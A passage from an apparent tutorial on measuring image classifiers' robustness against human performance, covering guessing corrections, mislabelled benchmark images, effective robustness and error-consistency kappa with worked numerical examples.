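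Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. If each question in the test above had two possible answers, and both people and the model guessed whenever they didn't know, then people knew 90% of the easy items and 80% of the hard ones, while the model knew 60% and 30%. From the easy items to the hard ones, the odds of knowing the answer fall by a factor of 2.25 for people and 3.5 for the model, so their losses, which looked the same before correcting for guessing, clearly differ.

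Wrong labels lower the highest score a learner can be expected to reach. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong, have an incorrect label, so a learner that recognized every object would score only about 64%. Choosing images because models fail on them raises the share of wrong labels. If 5% of a large collection is mislabelled and a model is right on 90% of the rest, it will appear to fail on roughly 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of the images, and about a third of those apparent failures are labelling errors. An experimenter should have people check the labels before attributing a drop on such a test to brittleness.

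### Effective robustness

With enough models, an experimenter can find out how large a drop in accuracy to expect instead of choosing a scale in advance. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) collected 204 image networks for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. For the 78 that had ordinary ImageNet training, they plotted accuracy on the original test against accuracy on a changed test. When they converted both accuracies to log odds, the points for ImageNetV2, one of the changed tests, lay almost exactly on a straight line.

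The line gives β(x), the accuracy to expect on the changed test from a network that scores x on the original. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

ρ = accuracy on the changed test − β(accuracy on the original test).

A network on the line has ρ = 0, even if it loses many points. Most methods for making networks robust left them close to the line. The main exceptions had trained on much more data. Several of these were 1 to 2 points above the line, but one that had trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. Networks that did well on artificial distortions, such as blur and noise, often gained little on natural changes, so the human and machine scores on distorted pictures described earlier are a poor guide to performance on natural changes.

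The same calculation can include people. Suppose the line for the earlier example divides every model's odds by 2.15. A model that starts at 95% is then expected to fall to 89.8%, so people, at 90%, have an effective robustness of 0.2 points. If models that start at 95% instead fall to 80%, people's effective robustness is 10 points. When no model scores near 95%, the experimenter has to extend the line beyond the data, and the result depends on how they extend it. On ImageNetV2, one network did start level with person D, who beat it by about 5 points on the new images.

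A network can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on the changed test than an ordinary network. On a test of neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist tiny deliberate alterations averaged 6.7 points above the line, but those built on a ResNet50 were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the changed test itself.

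### Failing on the same items

None of these scales shows which items caused the loss. Error consistency does, by asking whether two learners are right and wrong on the same items more often than chance would produce. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a proportion

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. If they actually agree on a proportion c_obs, their error consistency is

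κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

the correction for chance used earlier for the driver and the detector. The second ImageNet annotator and GoogLeNet make a small real example.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 219 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 7 |

The person and the network agreed on 226 of the 258 images, or 87.6%. Because the person was right on 88.0% and the network on 94.2%, they would agree on 83.6% by chance. Error consistency is therefore (0.876 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.25. Nearly all the evidence comes from the seven images that both got wrong, compared with about two expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls the measure error consistency because, when both learners are usually right, their few errors are the most informative trials.

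A low κ needs careful interpretation when the learners differ in accuracy, because that difference limits how high κ can be. If people are 90% accurate and a model is 65% accurate, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 25% of the items. Even if the model fails on every item that people fail on, κ can't exceed about 0.34. The best comparison is with how consistent people are with one another, and the two ImageNet annotators didn't overlap strongly in their predictions either.

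In the study by Shankar and colleagues, all five people missed the same 10 images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects. Only two images were on both lists, though that is more than the 0.1 or so expected by chance among 2,000 images. At least one person correctly labeled each of the other 25 images that every network missed.

In the example, people miss 100 of the 1,000 items on the changed test, and the model misses 350. If their errors are unrelated, people and the model should have about 35 in common. If they share nearly all 100, those items may be hard for almost anyone, perhaps because the picture is poor or the label is wrong. The model's other 250 or so errors are the ones to examine for brittleness, because people got those items right.
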